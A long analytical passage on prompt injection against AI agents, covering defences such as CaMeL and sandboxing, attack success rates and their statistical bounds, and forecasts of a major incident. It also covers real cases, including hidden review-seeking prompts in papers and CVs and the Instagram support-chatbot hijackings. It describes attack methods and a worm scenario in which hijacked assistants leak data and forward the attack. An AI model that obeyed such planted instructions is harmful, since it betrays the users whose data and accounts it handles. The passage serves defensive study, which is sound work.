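Fixed rules can have gaps. Anthropic restricted the web page tool in Claude's ordinary chat product to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. In July 2026 Willison described Ayush Paul's discovery that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened, which a hostile site could use to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow those links. Måløy got past Microsoft's first fix for the Word attack by changing the wording, but that wouldn't work here because the program itself blocks the links,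 however the attack is worded.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design called CaMeL. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send her accountant the document mentioned in Monday's meeting notes. One model sees only Maria's request and writes a program with four steps: open the notes, find the accountant's address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it. A second model reads the notes and picks out the address and the name, but has no tools. An instruction planted in the notes by a stranger can't add a fifth step, because the model that wrote the program never sees the notes.

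The stranger could still plant a false address, so the software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks that record against written rules. Under one possible rule, a private document could go only to an address in Maria's contacts, and the software would block any other address or ask her first. The check is ordinary code, so instructions in the notes can't override it. The two-model design Willison proposed in 2023 did not track values through the program.

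Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. It completed 77% of the tasks while enforcing its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also processed nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

A drop of seven percentage points is modest given the guarantee, but the benchmark leaves out some of the design's drawbacks. Somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the rules are too strict, the software will keep asking Maria for permission, and the study of paid developers suggests that she will eventually stop checking the requests carefully. Some jobs also fit the design badly. If Maria asks her assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the first model can't write the program in advance, because the steps depend on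 what the email says. The guarantee also covers only actions, so the second model can still return a summary of Maria's email that is misleading or written in verse.

A simpler version of the same idea exists for coding agents. Rehberger, whose attack on Claude Code started the argument about definitions, recommends running an unattended agent in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no access to passwords or keys. These limits also make the agent less useful to its owner, since tasks such as publishing software require both a network connection and a key.

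### From success rates to victims

A success rate of 2.0% sounds low, but attackers can choose many targets. Take 10,000 agents, each of which has the July benchmark's chance of giving way within 15 attempts. For Opus 5 the expected number of successes is

10,000 × 0.020 = 200

and for GPT-5.6 Sol it is

10,000 × 0.200 = 2,000

With the September figures, the same calculation gives 100 for Fable 5.1 and 850 for GPT-6 Astra. These totals assume 15 attempts on each target, or 150,000 attempts in all. An attacker who sent only one message to each target would expect about 20 successes against Opus 5 and 310 against Sol.

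If the targets are independent, the number of successes will be close to the average. The standard deviation for Opus 5 is about 14, so the attacker would nearly always get between 170 and 230. But the targets are copies of the same model, and an attacker would probably send them all similar text. In the extreme case, where the text works on every copy or on none, the attacker has a 2% chance of 10,000 successes and a 98% chance of none. The average is still 200, but most attacks would fail completely and an occasional one would be a disaster, instead of each producing a steady trickle of victims who may never hear of each other.

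Reality is presumably somewhere in between, but in either case the totals are too high as a forecast because they assume that every target is running an agent with the right tools and that the attacker's text reaches its context window during a suitable task. The model's provider might also notice 150,000 similar messages and block them. TechRepublic similarly points out that OpenAI's percentages measure success in test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

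### What zero successes can show

In some tests, no attacks succeeded. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were public on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, so it couldn't have trained its models on them. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

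A true success rate above zero could still produce this result by luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − p)⁷²⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.42%

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. So if the attempts were independent, the result would rule out a success rate much above 0.4% with reasonable confidence.

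The 720 attempts probably weren't independent, because they covered only 72 scenarios, an average of ten attempts each. A model that resists an attack once will most likely resist it again in the same scenario, so repeats add less information than new scenarios would. If repeats always had the same outcome, Trajectory Labs would in effect have run 72 trials, and the upper bound would be about 4%. The correct upper bound is between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how similar the repeats were.

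Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem, and no recalculation will fix it. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample, and a real attacker looks for a different kind. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of the scenarios from an earlier competition between human attackers. The people had found a working attack in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%. The model and the tasks were the same, so the attacker's skill alone raised the rate more than sixfold.

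In the best-known public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and try to get it to reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, which cost him $500 in model fees and led Google to suspend the email account, and nobody got the secret. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of attempts), the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.05%. But every attempt targeted the same assistant, protected by the same short list of rules about email, and came from someone playing a game, so the bound may not hold for other setups or more determined attackers.

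Other tests of Opus 4.6 show that its resistance in the email challenge didn't extend to every setting. When Anthropic tested the model in a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. Someone who knew only about the email challenge and the coding test might have concluded in early 2026 that the model was practically immune.

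The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. By the same rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios. Even so, this is a large improvement on the company's previous Opus model, against which nearly a third of attempts succeeded when it had no safeguards.

### Is the problem nearly solved?

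Some developers have come close to saying that they have solved prompt injection. Cat Wu of Anthropic told an audience in July that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" on Claude Code, and that the risk of prompt injection or data theft was far lower than with the average human reviewer. When Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs result in August, Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the post should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". OpenAI has sounded more cautious. According to The Decoder, it conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

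Willison accepts much of the developers' case. After the email challenge, he wrote that the laboratories' training seemed to make these attacks much harder, and he agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions one by one. But he wants more independent confirmation, and he still would not recommend deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. He argues that someone with a better method could still succeed after six thousand failed attempts.

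Willison also doubts that any filter could catch every attack. For example, a software project's setup instructions might tell an agent to install a malicious package. Programmers routinely follow instructions like these, so the text may not look suspicious. He proposes working on agents that have no access to data or tools that could cause harm if an attack succeeded.

Bruce Schneier similarly considers prevention impossible in the general case, but sees developers getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader objected under his post that prevention is impossible at most for current designs, which put all text into a single stream, and that other designs might avoid the problem. Pant and colleagues' proof partly supports both of them, since it applies only to models of the usual design. Nobody in this argument disputes that attack success rates have fallen.

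They do disagree about the right comparison. Wu compares auto mode with a human reviewer who approves 86% of dangerous commands, and by that standard it looks very good. But a careless reviewer endangers one company, whereas an attack that gets past auto mode may work for a while against everyone who uses it. A fair comparison would count how many victims each failure could produce, which the published tests don't measure.

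They also differ on who the attacker is. Most of the planted text found on the web so far comes from people who copy famous phrases from each other, and the leading models are probably safe enough against them for ordinary work. There is much less evidence that the models are safe against a patient attacker with an automated tool like GPT-Red. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, but other groups could presumably build something similar, and the September benchmark already shows attack success rates rising for unchanged models as people invent new attacks.

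Shihipar's phrase is harder to defend than Wu's. An agent that rarely follows injected instructions can still have all three parts of the trifecta, and a lower success rate doesn't reduce how much an attacker can steal when an attack succeeds.

The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent can access. If a coding agent in an isolated environment fails once in a thousand attempts, its owner may lose an afternoon's work. An agent like Cline's, which exposed the company's publishing credentials to an intruder, can endanger everyone who installs the company's software.

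## Who predicted a headline incident, and in what words?

Willison says that about every six months since 2023 he has predicted a headline incident, meaning a harmful prompt injection in the wild that major general news outlets report. Others have predicted a worm, a limit on the damage, or no big story. These forecasts rarely describe the same event, so their wording matters as much as their dates.

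Outsiders can check a forecast only if it has a deadline and a resolution criterion, the written rule for deciding whether it came true. A probability also helps, because someone who gave an event a 70% chance wasn't necessarily wrong if it didn't happen. Most of the forecasts below lack at least one of these.

### Two similar questions from 2023

The two earliest forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's estimates into one. Neither is about prompt injection, though someone searching for old predictions of it could easily think they are.

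Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) collected forecasts of when someone would first be reported to have used an agent to do significant real-world harm. Auto-GPT was an early program that let a language model work through a task by itself. Forty-three people answered over four weeks in May and June 2023. Their combined forecast had a median of 5 May 2024. It gave a 50% chance of a date between 30 November 2023 and 13 January 2025, and a 4.3% chance of one after the end of 2026.

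This description would presumably have covered a stranger who hijacked someone's agent and emptied their bank account, but also a fraudster who used their own agent to cheat pensioners without any prompt injection. The question was still unresolved in November 2025, which could mean nothing had qualified or only that nobody had ruled on it yet. Metaculus has scheduled the resolution for 1 January 2027.

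In September 2023 Metaculus opened *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), a question on whether a major cyberattack would use language models "in some important way" before 1 January 2025. It resolved as No, with the 132 forecasters putting the chance at 0.4% by the end. The question also covered attacks in which the model was the attacker's own tool, for writing malware or phishing emails, whereas in a prompt injection the model usually works for the victim. A much larger version of Morris II, the worm that spread between email assistants, would probably have counted too, because it needs language models to spread. The No is therefore some evidence that nothing on that scale happened before 2025. The 0.4% has limited value as a forecast, since forecasters could keep updating until the deadline, when they already knew how 2024 had gone.

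Willison was talking specifically about prompt injection when he told RedMonk in December 2023 that somebody would inevitably lose money this way. He gave no date, so his prediction could never be proven wrong.

### A market on incidents in 2025

The columnist Rob Toews included a "first real AI safety incident" among his ten Forbes predictions for 2025. He meant AI systems acting against human interests, not attackers hijacking them. Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, gave the prediction a 40% chance in the market *The first real AI safety incident will occur*. The market's creator promised to resolve it however Toews did, even if others disagreed.

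Another user, ProjectVictory, took up the idea in *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* and tried to make the rules more objective. The market covered 13 possible events, from deadly car accidents to blackmail by an AI. One was any incident involving prompt injection "in production", meaning in a system with real users. Traders put the probability of that event at 76% on 18 April 2025, and it had fallen to 70% by 24 May.

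The fall doesn't mean that traders had become more relaxed about prompt injection. Suppose such incidents arrive at a steady average rate, and that on 18 April, with 257 days left in the year, the chance of at least one was 76%. If none had happened by 24 May, with 221 days left, the chance should have been

1 − 0.24^(221/257) ≈ 71%

The market showed almost exactly that. The agreement may be partly luck, because the market was small, apparently with only 27 traders for all 13 events.

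The harm could be very minor, such as using an injection to get somebody banned from a public chat room. But the attack had to affect other users, so getting round a model's restrictions or extracting its system prompt didn't count. The standard of proof was stricter, requiring confirmation that a deliberate prompt injection had caused the incident. ProjectVictory's rules for security incidents also excluded flaws that someone reported and fixed before they did damage, which would presumably have ruled out EchoLeak.

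So the 70% is not the probability of a headline incident. In *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, the same traders also forecast something closer to one, a security incident in which a model in use exposed sensitive data, gave access to a protected system or caused the loss of important data. They put its probability at 45% in April and 35% in May, half the figure for the broader event. Even that incident could have counted without a prompt injection or any news coverage.

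A commenter, William Gunn, complained that real incidents are never as direct and unambiguous as the rules required, and proposed using public incident databases, including the OECD's. ProjectVictory agreed to watch them but refused to resolve anything on speculation or rumour. That caution looks sensible in hindsight, because the OECD's database later listed financial losses from Zscaler's payment pages that Zscaler had not found. It is unclear how ProjectVictory resolved the event about prompt injection.

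### The poll at ICLR

Jagielski (2025) informally polled people he met at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in late April 2025. He asked them, most of whom worked on security or privacy, for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected to happen that year, and reported their answers in *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*.

Jagielski named 22 people he had asked, including Edoardo Debenedetti, first author on the CaMeL paper, and Eric Wallace of OpenAI, who had proposed the instruction hierarchy. They were well informed, but their opinions were not all independent. Seven worked at ETH Zurich and another seven at Google or Google DeepMind, so many of them were colleagues and had probably discussed the subject before.

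He sorted the answers into clusters, and one person could belong to several. The number in each heading doesn't always match the number of names listed below it.

| Worst outcome expected in 2025 | Count in the heading | Names listed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | 12 | 11 |
| Data theft | 11 | 12 |
| Widespread influence on people's opinions | 5 | 5 |
| Direct loss of money | 3 | 3 |
| Attacks on self-driving cars | 1 | 0 |

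Malicious code and data theft were practically tied. Malicious code was one vote ahead according to the headings, but counting the names puts data theft ahead by one.

In the typical scenario for malicious code, a coding agent reads an untrusted file from the internet, writes something harmful because of it, and submits the change to a person who accepts it. This scenario worried Jagielski most, because people already trusted coding agents to install software and write long stretches of code. A couple of people thought the danger was overrated. They argued that most coding agents would work inside a single codebase that their owners trusted, and that an employee who wanted to sabotage it could write the bad code directly. Programmers are also a smaller and better-informed group of potential victims than the general public.

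People who expected data theft disagreed about how large it would be. Some imagined leaks affecting a few individuals, while others were thinking of company secrets. A few expected attackers to use the stolen information mainly to trick someone into doing something, as in phishing.

The case for widespread influence as the worst outcome depended on judging harm by how far it spreads. Changing which coffee maker an assistant recommends is a small harm, but it could happen everywhere, and to political opinions as well as purchases. John Kirchenbauer of the University of Maryland conceded that the other predictions were more eye-catching, but thought influence campaigns would be very hard to detect while in progress. If he was right, they were the predicted outcome least likely to reach a newspaper.

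Only three people mentioned losing money directly, through agents that control a browser or through automated trading. Some trading firms use models to act on news within moments, which leaves no time for a person to check. The one person who mentioned self-driving cars wanted to extend the forecast to 2026 and was unsure how quickly China would deploy them.

Jagielski remembered only Debenedetti mentioning defences. He took the other forecasters' silence as an implicit forecast that nobody would solve prompt injection in 2025. He added that the question itself may have encouraged them to leave defences out, since the worst attack of the year would hit some poorly defended system even if a well-defended one existed.

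The poll is a good record of what worried specialists, but it doesn't forecast a headline incident well, because someone who named data theft as the worst outcome might have expected anything from one leaked inbox to a catastrophe. Jagielski admitted that the question was so ambiguous that it might not have a clear answer even in hindsight.

### The people who expected no big story

Five of the poll's respondents are in a cluster of people who thought prompt injection wouldn't be that bad in 2025, and four of them are in other clusters too. Nikola Jovanović of ETH Zurich, for example, is also listed under malicious code, data theft and money. These views are consistent, because a person can think malicious code is the worst thing that will happen and still not expect it to be very bad.

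Juliette Pluto of Google DeepMind gave the clearest test in the poll, and probably the clearest of any forecast here. Pluto predicted that 2025 would pass without "a news story about an indirect prompt injection in the wild" in two major publications, with the New York Times and the Washington Post as examples. This excludes a customer who talks a shop's chatbot into a discount, because that attack is direct, and a demonstration like EchoLeak, because it wasn't used in a real attack. Pluto didn't require any harm, so even a harmless prank on real users could have proved the forecast wrong if two major publications had covered it.

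Javier Rando of ETH Zurich agreed that there would be no major news story in 2025. He expected criminals to have other attacks that were easier and more profitable, and described prompt injection as slow, with "a sparse success signal". He presumably meant that an attacker learns little from each failure about what to try next.

Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University was the only forecaster to give a dollar figure, guessing "less than $10M in damages by the end of 2025". Zhang thought people would not give agents enough access for an attacker to do much harm, either because the agents weren't capable enough or because people would be slow to adopt them. The guess presumably covers all attacks combined. Nobody keeps a running total, so it would be hard to prove wrong unless a single attack caused a very large loss.

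Pluto's test and Zhang's are different. A $1 million theft reported by two newspapers would refute Pluto but not Zhang's guess. If thousands of people each lost a few thousand dollars and neither paper reported it, Zhang would be wrong and Pluto right.

Jovanović thought the second pattern more likely than a disaster at a big company. He thought the people most at risk were enthusiasts who can connect an agent to everything they own but don't know enough to see the danger. Zhang expected something similar for coding agents, since companies control their software and review changes more strictly than individual developers do. Jagielski quoted no separate prediction from the fifth person in the cluster, Robin Staab, who is also at ETH Zurich.

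Jagielski asked readers to email any good examples from real use and promised a follow-up at the end of 2025, but no follow-up seems to have appeared.

### "In the next six months"

Before those forecasts resolved, Willison predicted the opposite. On Corey Quinn's podcast, Screaming in the Cloud, he said he was "very confident" that in the next six months there would be "a headline grabbing security breach that was caused by this set of problems". He had just explained the lethal trifecta, so he seems to have meant data theft.

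He had still not seen anyone exploit the trifecta in the wild. He thought this was because most developers were only tinkering, and few had connected enough systems to valuable work for an attacker to bother. The forecast therefore depended on both how quickly people would adopt agents and how easily attackers could fool the agents. Zhang had used the same reasoning to argue that damage would be low.

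It isn't clear when the six months began. Willison (2025) linked to the episode on 13 August and wrote that he had recorded it a few weeks earlier. But in the episode, Quinn mentions having met him the week before at an Anthropic conference, which took place on 22 May, so they probably recorded it around the end of May. Six months from then was around the end of November 2025. Listeners who heard the episode in August might reasonably have counted to mid-February 2026. Someone published the altered version of Cline a few days after even that later deadline.

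In September, Willison spoke to The Economist for an article on why AI systems might never be secure. The magazine reported his view that something expensive was only a matter of time, and quoted him as saying that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". The article, which Willison (2025) excerpted on his blog, also mentioned that the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear. Willison clearly had more than press coverage in mind, since a major publication was already writing about the danger and an embarrassing case of it.

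### A "Challenger disaster" within 2026

Willison renewed the forecast on the podcast Oxide and Friends on 6 January 2026. "I think we're due a Challenger disaster with respect to coding agent security," he said. Oxide and Friends' *Predictions 2026!!* (2026) lists this as a one-year prediction.

Willison chose the name mainly for the disaster's cause rather than its size. NASA had kept launching shuttles with a part that engineers knew to be unreliable, and each safe flight made the next seem safer, until Challenger broke apart in 1986. Willison saw the same habit in himself. He runs coding agents with almost unlimited control of his computer and feels a little better about it every time nothing goes wrong. He didn't specify how much damage would make an incident a Challenger disaster, but the worst version he could imagine was a worm that infects programmers' computers and adds itself to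 the software packages they publish.

Two days later, Willison (2026) admitted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that he predicted a headline-grabbing attack every six months, "and every six months it doesn't happen". He called the Challenger forecast the latest version of that prediction. If so, the disaster has to involve prompt injection and make headlines, whereas "coding agent security" by itself could cover an agent that wipes a company's database by accident.

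In the same episode, Willison predicted that the industry would solve sandboxing during 2026, so that people could run a stranger's code without risk to their files. This is compatible with his forecast of a disaster, though a good sandbox would limit what a hijacked agent could destroy. He gave no figures for the disaster but was much more specific about a third prediction, that New Zealand's kākāpō parrots would have an outstanding breeding season. About 250 of the birds were left, the trees they depend on were in fruit, and all 87 females of breeding age might lay.

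### The first forecast of a worm

The compromise of Cline in February 2026 prompted a more specific prediction. On 5 March, in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, the free-software developer Lemmer-Webber (2026) called the case the first real hint of such a worm, though not yet an example of one. The intruder had installed an AI agent on other people's machines but given it nothing to do. Lemmer-Webber expected the next intruder to give the agent instructions.

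She made four predictions about the first major worm:

- It will start in an open-source project that uses AI tools to review or write code.
- It will happen among free and open-source software projects before it reaches other fields.
- It will use passwords and keys on each infected machine to spread to further projects.
- It will behave differently each time, probably switching methods between attacks, which will make it harder to detect than an ordinary worm.

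This gives an investigator plenty to check after the event, but the timing is much vaguer. "Months" sets no deadline, although nine had passed by December. Lemmer-Webber said she was "convinced" but gave no probability. Her forecast also didn't require the worm to make the news, but she expected it to get into many systems whose owners had never chosen to use AI agents, and it would be surprising if nobody reported that.

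### Willison's later remarks

In an interview that Lenny's Newsletter published on 2 April 2026, Willison repeated that a Challenger disaster was coming and that it would be "very, very, very bad", but he didn't give a deadline this time. His example of the story that hadn't yet appeared was an attacker using prompt injection to steal a million dollars. That is less than the "millions" he had mentioned to The Economist, but the two remarks roughly indicate the size he had in mind, which is far above the $47,000 from the Freysa game.

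He also said that he had made some version of the prediction every six months for three years, but the dated statements described here don't cover every six-month period. Later in the interview, he mentioned that people had lost Bitcoin wallets through OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's intruder installed. He didn't attribute those losses to prompt injection or treat them as the predicted event.

The show's description of the episode, *An AI state of the union* on Lenny's Newsletter, softened the claim slightly, saying the lethal trifecta "will likely lead to" a disaster. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, had already interviewed Sander Schulhoff, who tests AI systems by attacking them. The notes for that episode advertised an explanation of why major AI security incidents hadn't happened yet "(but soon will)". That forecast is too vague to score, but it shows that Willison wasn't the only guest who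 expected a major incident.

On 20 May, after Google announced Gemini Spark, an assistant that would connect to users' email, calendars and documents, Willison named Spark as a strong candidate for the "agent security challenger disaster", which he noted had still not happened. His January forecast had included the word "coding", but his May description left it out. Spark is a general assistant, so a disaster there would match the May description but not, strictly speaking, the January forecast. Small changes like this make it easier for a forecaster to claim success afterwards, even if nobody intends that.

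He returned to the January wording on 8 August, when he wrote about Anthropic's evidence that auto mode protects its coding agent. He said he was "on the record" with a prediction for 2026 and would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year". This is his clearest statement of the deadline, and he evidently means 31 December 2026 rather than 6 January 2027, a full year after the podcast.

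Willison's posts about prompt injection between then and early November don't mention the forecast again. But in late August he conceded that Rehberger's attack on Claude Code wasn't really a prompt injection, and that could affect how the forecast is judged. If someone used a similar method to cause a disaster with coding agents before the new year, it would fit his words on the podcast but not his description two days later.

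### A worm in everyone's inbox

Daniel Miessler, a security writer who had warned since 2023 about agents with too much access, made the most recent of these forecasts on 18 August 2026 in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*. He imagined an attacker who has spent months or years collecting email addresses, web forms and other places where an AI might read a stranger's text. The attacker waits until enough people have connected an assistant to their messages, then plants an instruction that makes each assistant send private data out and forward the attack to its owner's contacts.

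Miessler expected the right conditions for the worm he predicted in late 2026 or early 2027. By then, he thought, freely available models without restrictions would match or surpass GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 and help attackers find injections that work on the best-defended products. His worm would need only an address book to spread, rather than programmers' credentials like Lemmer-Webber's.

Miessler's wording is more cautious than it first appears. He called a worm "one form the first big AI hack could take" and gave no probability. Near the end he was bolder, writing that he saw the combination of prompt injection and so many connected assistants "as one that will hit soon". If early 2027 passes without a major incident, critics could fault him for the second statement, but he could still defend the first.

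He also described a quieter version, in which the attacker uses stolen passwords against selected targets instead of dumping everything online. Victims of a public dump would notice within hours and start changing their passwords, but the quieter attack could go on for months. The forecast could therefore look wrong in early 2027 even if such an attack had started on schedule.

### The forecasts in order

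The table includes the two Metaculus questions for comparison, although neither is about prompt injection as such.

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Probability or confidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Metaculus | Someone uses an agent to do significant real-world harm | None; median date 5 May 2024 | 4.3% after 2026 | A report of significant harm |
| September 2023 | Metaculus | A major cyberattack uses language models in an important way | End of 2024 | 0.4% at the close | Resolved No |
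| December 2023 | Willison | Someone loses money to a prompt injection | None | "Inevitable" | None |
| April 2025 | Manifold traders | Any incident involving prompt injection in production | End of 2025 | 76%, then 70% in May | Confirmed, deliberate, and affects other users |
| April 2025 | Juliette Pluto | No news story about an indirect injection in the wild | End of 2025 | None | Two major publications |
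| April 2025 | Javier Rando | No major news story; other attacks pay better | End of 2025 | None | None |
| April 2025 | Yiming Zhang | Damage stays below $10 million | End of 2025 | A guess | The sum, with no method for adding it up |
| About May 2025 | Willison | A headline-grabbing breach | Six months | "Very confident" | None |
| September 2025 | Willison | Something expensive happens | None | "Only a matter of time" | None; he mentions millions of dollars |
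| January 2026 | Willison | A "Challenger disaster" for coding agents | End of 2026 | None | None |
| March 2026 | Lemmer-Webber | The first AI agent worm | "Months away, if that" | "Convinced" | Four predicted features |
| August 2026 | Miessler | A worm that spreads through AI assistants reading email | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None | None |

The dates for the ICLR answers are the conference dates. "Only a matter of time" is The Economist's paraphrase of Willison.

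Pluto is the only forecaster in the table who used newspaper coverage as a test, and Pluto predicted that it wouldn't happen. Willison included headlines in his prediction but never specified which papers would have to run the story or how much harm it would have to describe, so readers could disagree about whether a given story fulfilled it. The deadline for the "Challenger disaster" he predicted is 31 December 2026, and Miessler's forecast period runs into the new year, so both forecasts were still open in early December.

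## Has the predicted incident happened?

By December 2026, the press had covered several real cases that someone had called prompt injection. In the largest, hackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through a support chatbot. Whether any of these cases was the predicted incident depends on what the prediction requires, and "a prompt injection makes major news" contains five conditions.

### Five conditions

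To count as the predicted incident, an attack must use prompt injection, occur in the wild, and harm someone. Major general news outlets must also report it and identify injection as the cause. People can reasonably disagree about how strictly to read each condition.

| Condition | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| It was prompt injection | Somebody talked a model into something its owner didn't want | A model followed instructions in text it was only meant to read |
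| It was in the wild | Somebody aimed the text at a real target | An agent in real use obeyed the text |
| Someone was harmed | A company suffered embarrassment, or users faced a risk | Identifiable people lost money, data or access |
| Major general outlets reported it | One newspaper or news agency ran a story | Two or more newsrooms did their own reporting |
| They identified injection as the cause | An article quotes an expert who uses the term | The victim or an investigator traced the harm to it |

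The prediction has five conditions, and each can be read in two ways, which gives 2⁵ = 32 versions of the prediction. A single event can fulfil some versions but not others.

The loosest version of the prediction is too broad to be useful. It would include DPD's swearing chatbot, which The Economist gave as a real-world example of prompt injection, although customers had manipulated it directly and the only harm was embarrassment to the company. That incident happened before most people had made the prediction, and they clearly had something else in mind.

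The condition about news outlets is awkward to apply because newspapers reprint each other's work. Juliette Pluto's forecast at ICLR, as Jagielski recorded it, was about a story that "appears in two major publications", and under a literal reading one widely reprinted article could be enough. The New York Times' article on the Instagram accounts also ran in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, and a Reuters analysis of the same case ran in the Miami Herald.

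### What the press has covered

Much of the coverage explains the danger without reporting a new attack. The best example is The Economist's September 2025 article, which Willison (2025) called the clearest explanation he had seen in a mainstream publication.

Other articles describe researchers' demonstrations, and their headlines can be misleading. In July 2026 Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, covered four teams of researchers who "just broke AI agents four ways in ten days". Their targets included Claude's Chrome extension and an agent's memory. Someone counting incidents from headlines might record four attacks here, when the correct number is zero. Most of the coverage of EchoLeak and of Måløy's self-copying Word documents also describes researchers' demonstrations.

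Articles about real attempts are rarer, and many appear only in the specialist press. Infosecurity Magazine, for example, reported that Zscaler had found web pages with instructions for AI agents to send cryptocurrency. The pages had no known victims.

General newspapers have also covered real attempts. In 2025 they reported on academics and job applicants trying to get a better assessment from an AI, which is quite different from the thefts forecasters had worried about.

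### Hidden text in papers and CVs

On 1 July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that academics had hidden instructions to AI tools in their research papers. *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity* (Price, 2025) quotes a Japan Times report that Nikkei had found 17 such papers from 14 universities in eight countries. The instructions asked for favourable reviews, and the academics hid them from human readers with white text or tiny type. The Guardian covered the story on 14 July in *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025). Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* lists Columbia, Peking University and the National University of Singapore among the institutions.

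Hiding instructions for a chatbot in an academic paper is indirect prompt injection. Journals and conferences ask specialists to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot. The reviewer is then the user, and the paper's author is the outsider who planted the instruction. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, called the trick an obvious extension of hiding instructions in CVs. He thought the first example dated from early 2023, when Mark Riedl got Bing to say he was an expert on time travel.

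None of these reports shows that a hidden prompt got a paper a better review. HOP, a Dutch news agency for higher education, tried the trick and found that it worked, according to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*. The test shows that a chatbot can follow such a prompt, but not that any real reviewer's chatbot did.

The New York Times covered the CV version in October, in an article that The Star reprinted as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). A British recruiter, Louis Taylor, turned all the text in an engineer's CV black and found a hidden line asking ChatGPT to praise the candidate. Two other applicants told the Times that they had received more interviews after adding hidden text. The text may have helped, but neither could know how many interviews they would have got without it.

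The Independent also covered the trick, calling it prompt injection, and quoted experts who said it usually doesn't work, partly because many recruiters rely on fixed "knockout" questions, which hidden text can't influence.

In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Kingery (2026) reports that researchers at Duke University and elsewhere found hidden instructions in at least 1% of 200,000 CVs from a popular hiring platform. Khodayari and colleagues found planted text on about one web page in 124,000, so it was over a thousand times more common in this sample of CVs. The difference makes sense, because applicants have good reason to expect an AI reader and something definite to gain from influencing it.

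### Pluto's forecast for 2025

Taken literally, Pluto's forecast that no real case would reach two major publications in 2025 failed on 14 July, less than three months after the conference. By then, both Nikkei and The Guardian had covered the hidden instructions, which were indirect injections aimed at real reviewers. Pluto named the New York Times and the Washington Post only as examples, so other major publications also counted.

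Pluto's best defence is the definition Jagielski gave when introducing the poll, which described prompt injection as malicious text that leads a model to do something harmful to the user. By that definition, a hidden line that no chatbot obeyed is only an attempt, and nobody has identified a reviewer whom one of these papers misled. Pluto also said that indirect prompt injection wasn't a great worry compared with other risks from AI, and seventeen papers containing hidden requests for praise give little reason to change that view.

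But Pluto's test counted publications and didn't mention harm, and it seems fairest to score it as written. On that basis the forecast was wrong, although the opinion behind it holds up well.

Willison's forecast from the same period, that a "headline grabbing" breach would happen within six months, did worse. On 10 December 2025, about two weeks after the earlier of the forecast's two possible deadlines, Willison wrote that there had still been no headline-grabbing examples that had caused "real economic harm".

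### The Instagram hijackings

Meta introduced an AI support chatbot in March 2026 for people who had lost access to their accounts or received a mistaken penalty. Until then, many of them could not reach a person for help. From around 17 April, hackers used the chatbot to take over other people's Instagram accounts.

Hackers took over Instagram accounts simply by naming an account and asking the chatbot to link it to their own email address. The chatbot sent a code to that address, which let the hacker reset the account's password. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that this worked on any account without two-factor authentication, a setting that requires a second proof of identity.

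404 Media broke the story on 1 June in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. The victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora; a senior US Space Force official; and the Obama White House, whose account had been dormant since 2017. Some hackers used the accounts to post pro-Iran messages. Others wanted the account names, since short ones are valuable. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a hackers' channel claimed that the stolen names could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

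Meta told Maine's attorney general that it had notified at least 20,225 people of a compromised account. Isaac and Tan (2026) reported in the New York Times article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* that internal documents gave a total of about 34,000 affected accounts. The hackers breached about 20,000 of these, gaining access to email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. They changed the user names of more than 3,500.

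So the attack happened in the wild, caused real harm and was reported by major outlets. Whether it meets the remaining conditions depends on whether it was prompt injection. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, published on 3 June, said experts placed the attack in a class known as "prompt injection". It also reported that Meta's shares had fallen by more than 5%, although investors were already nervous about the company's spending on AI.

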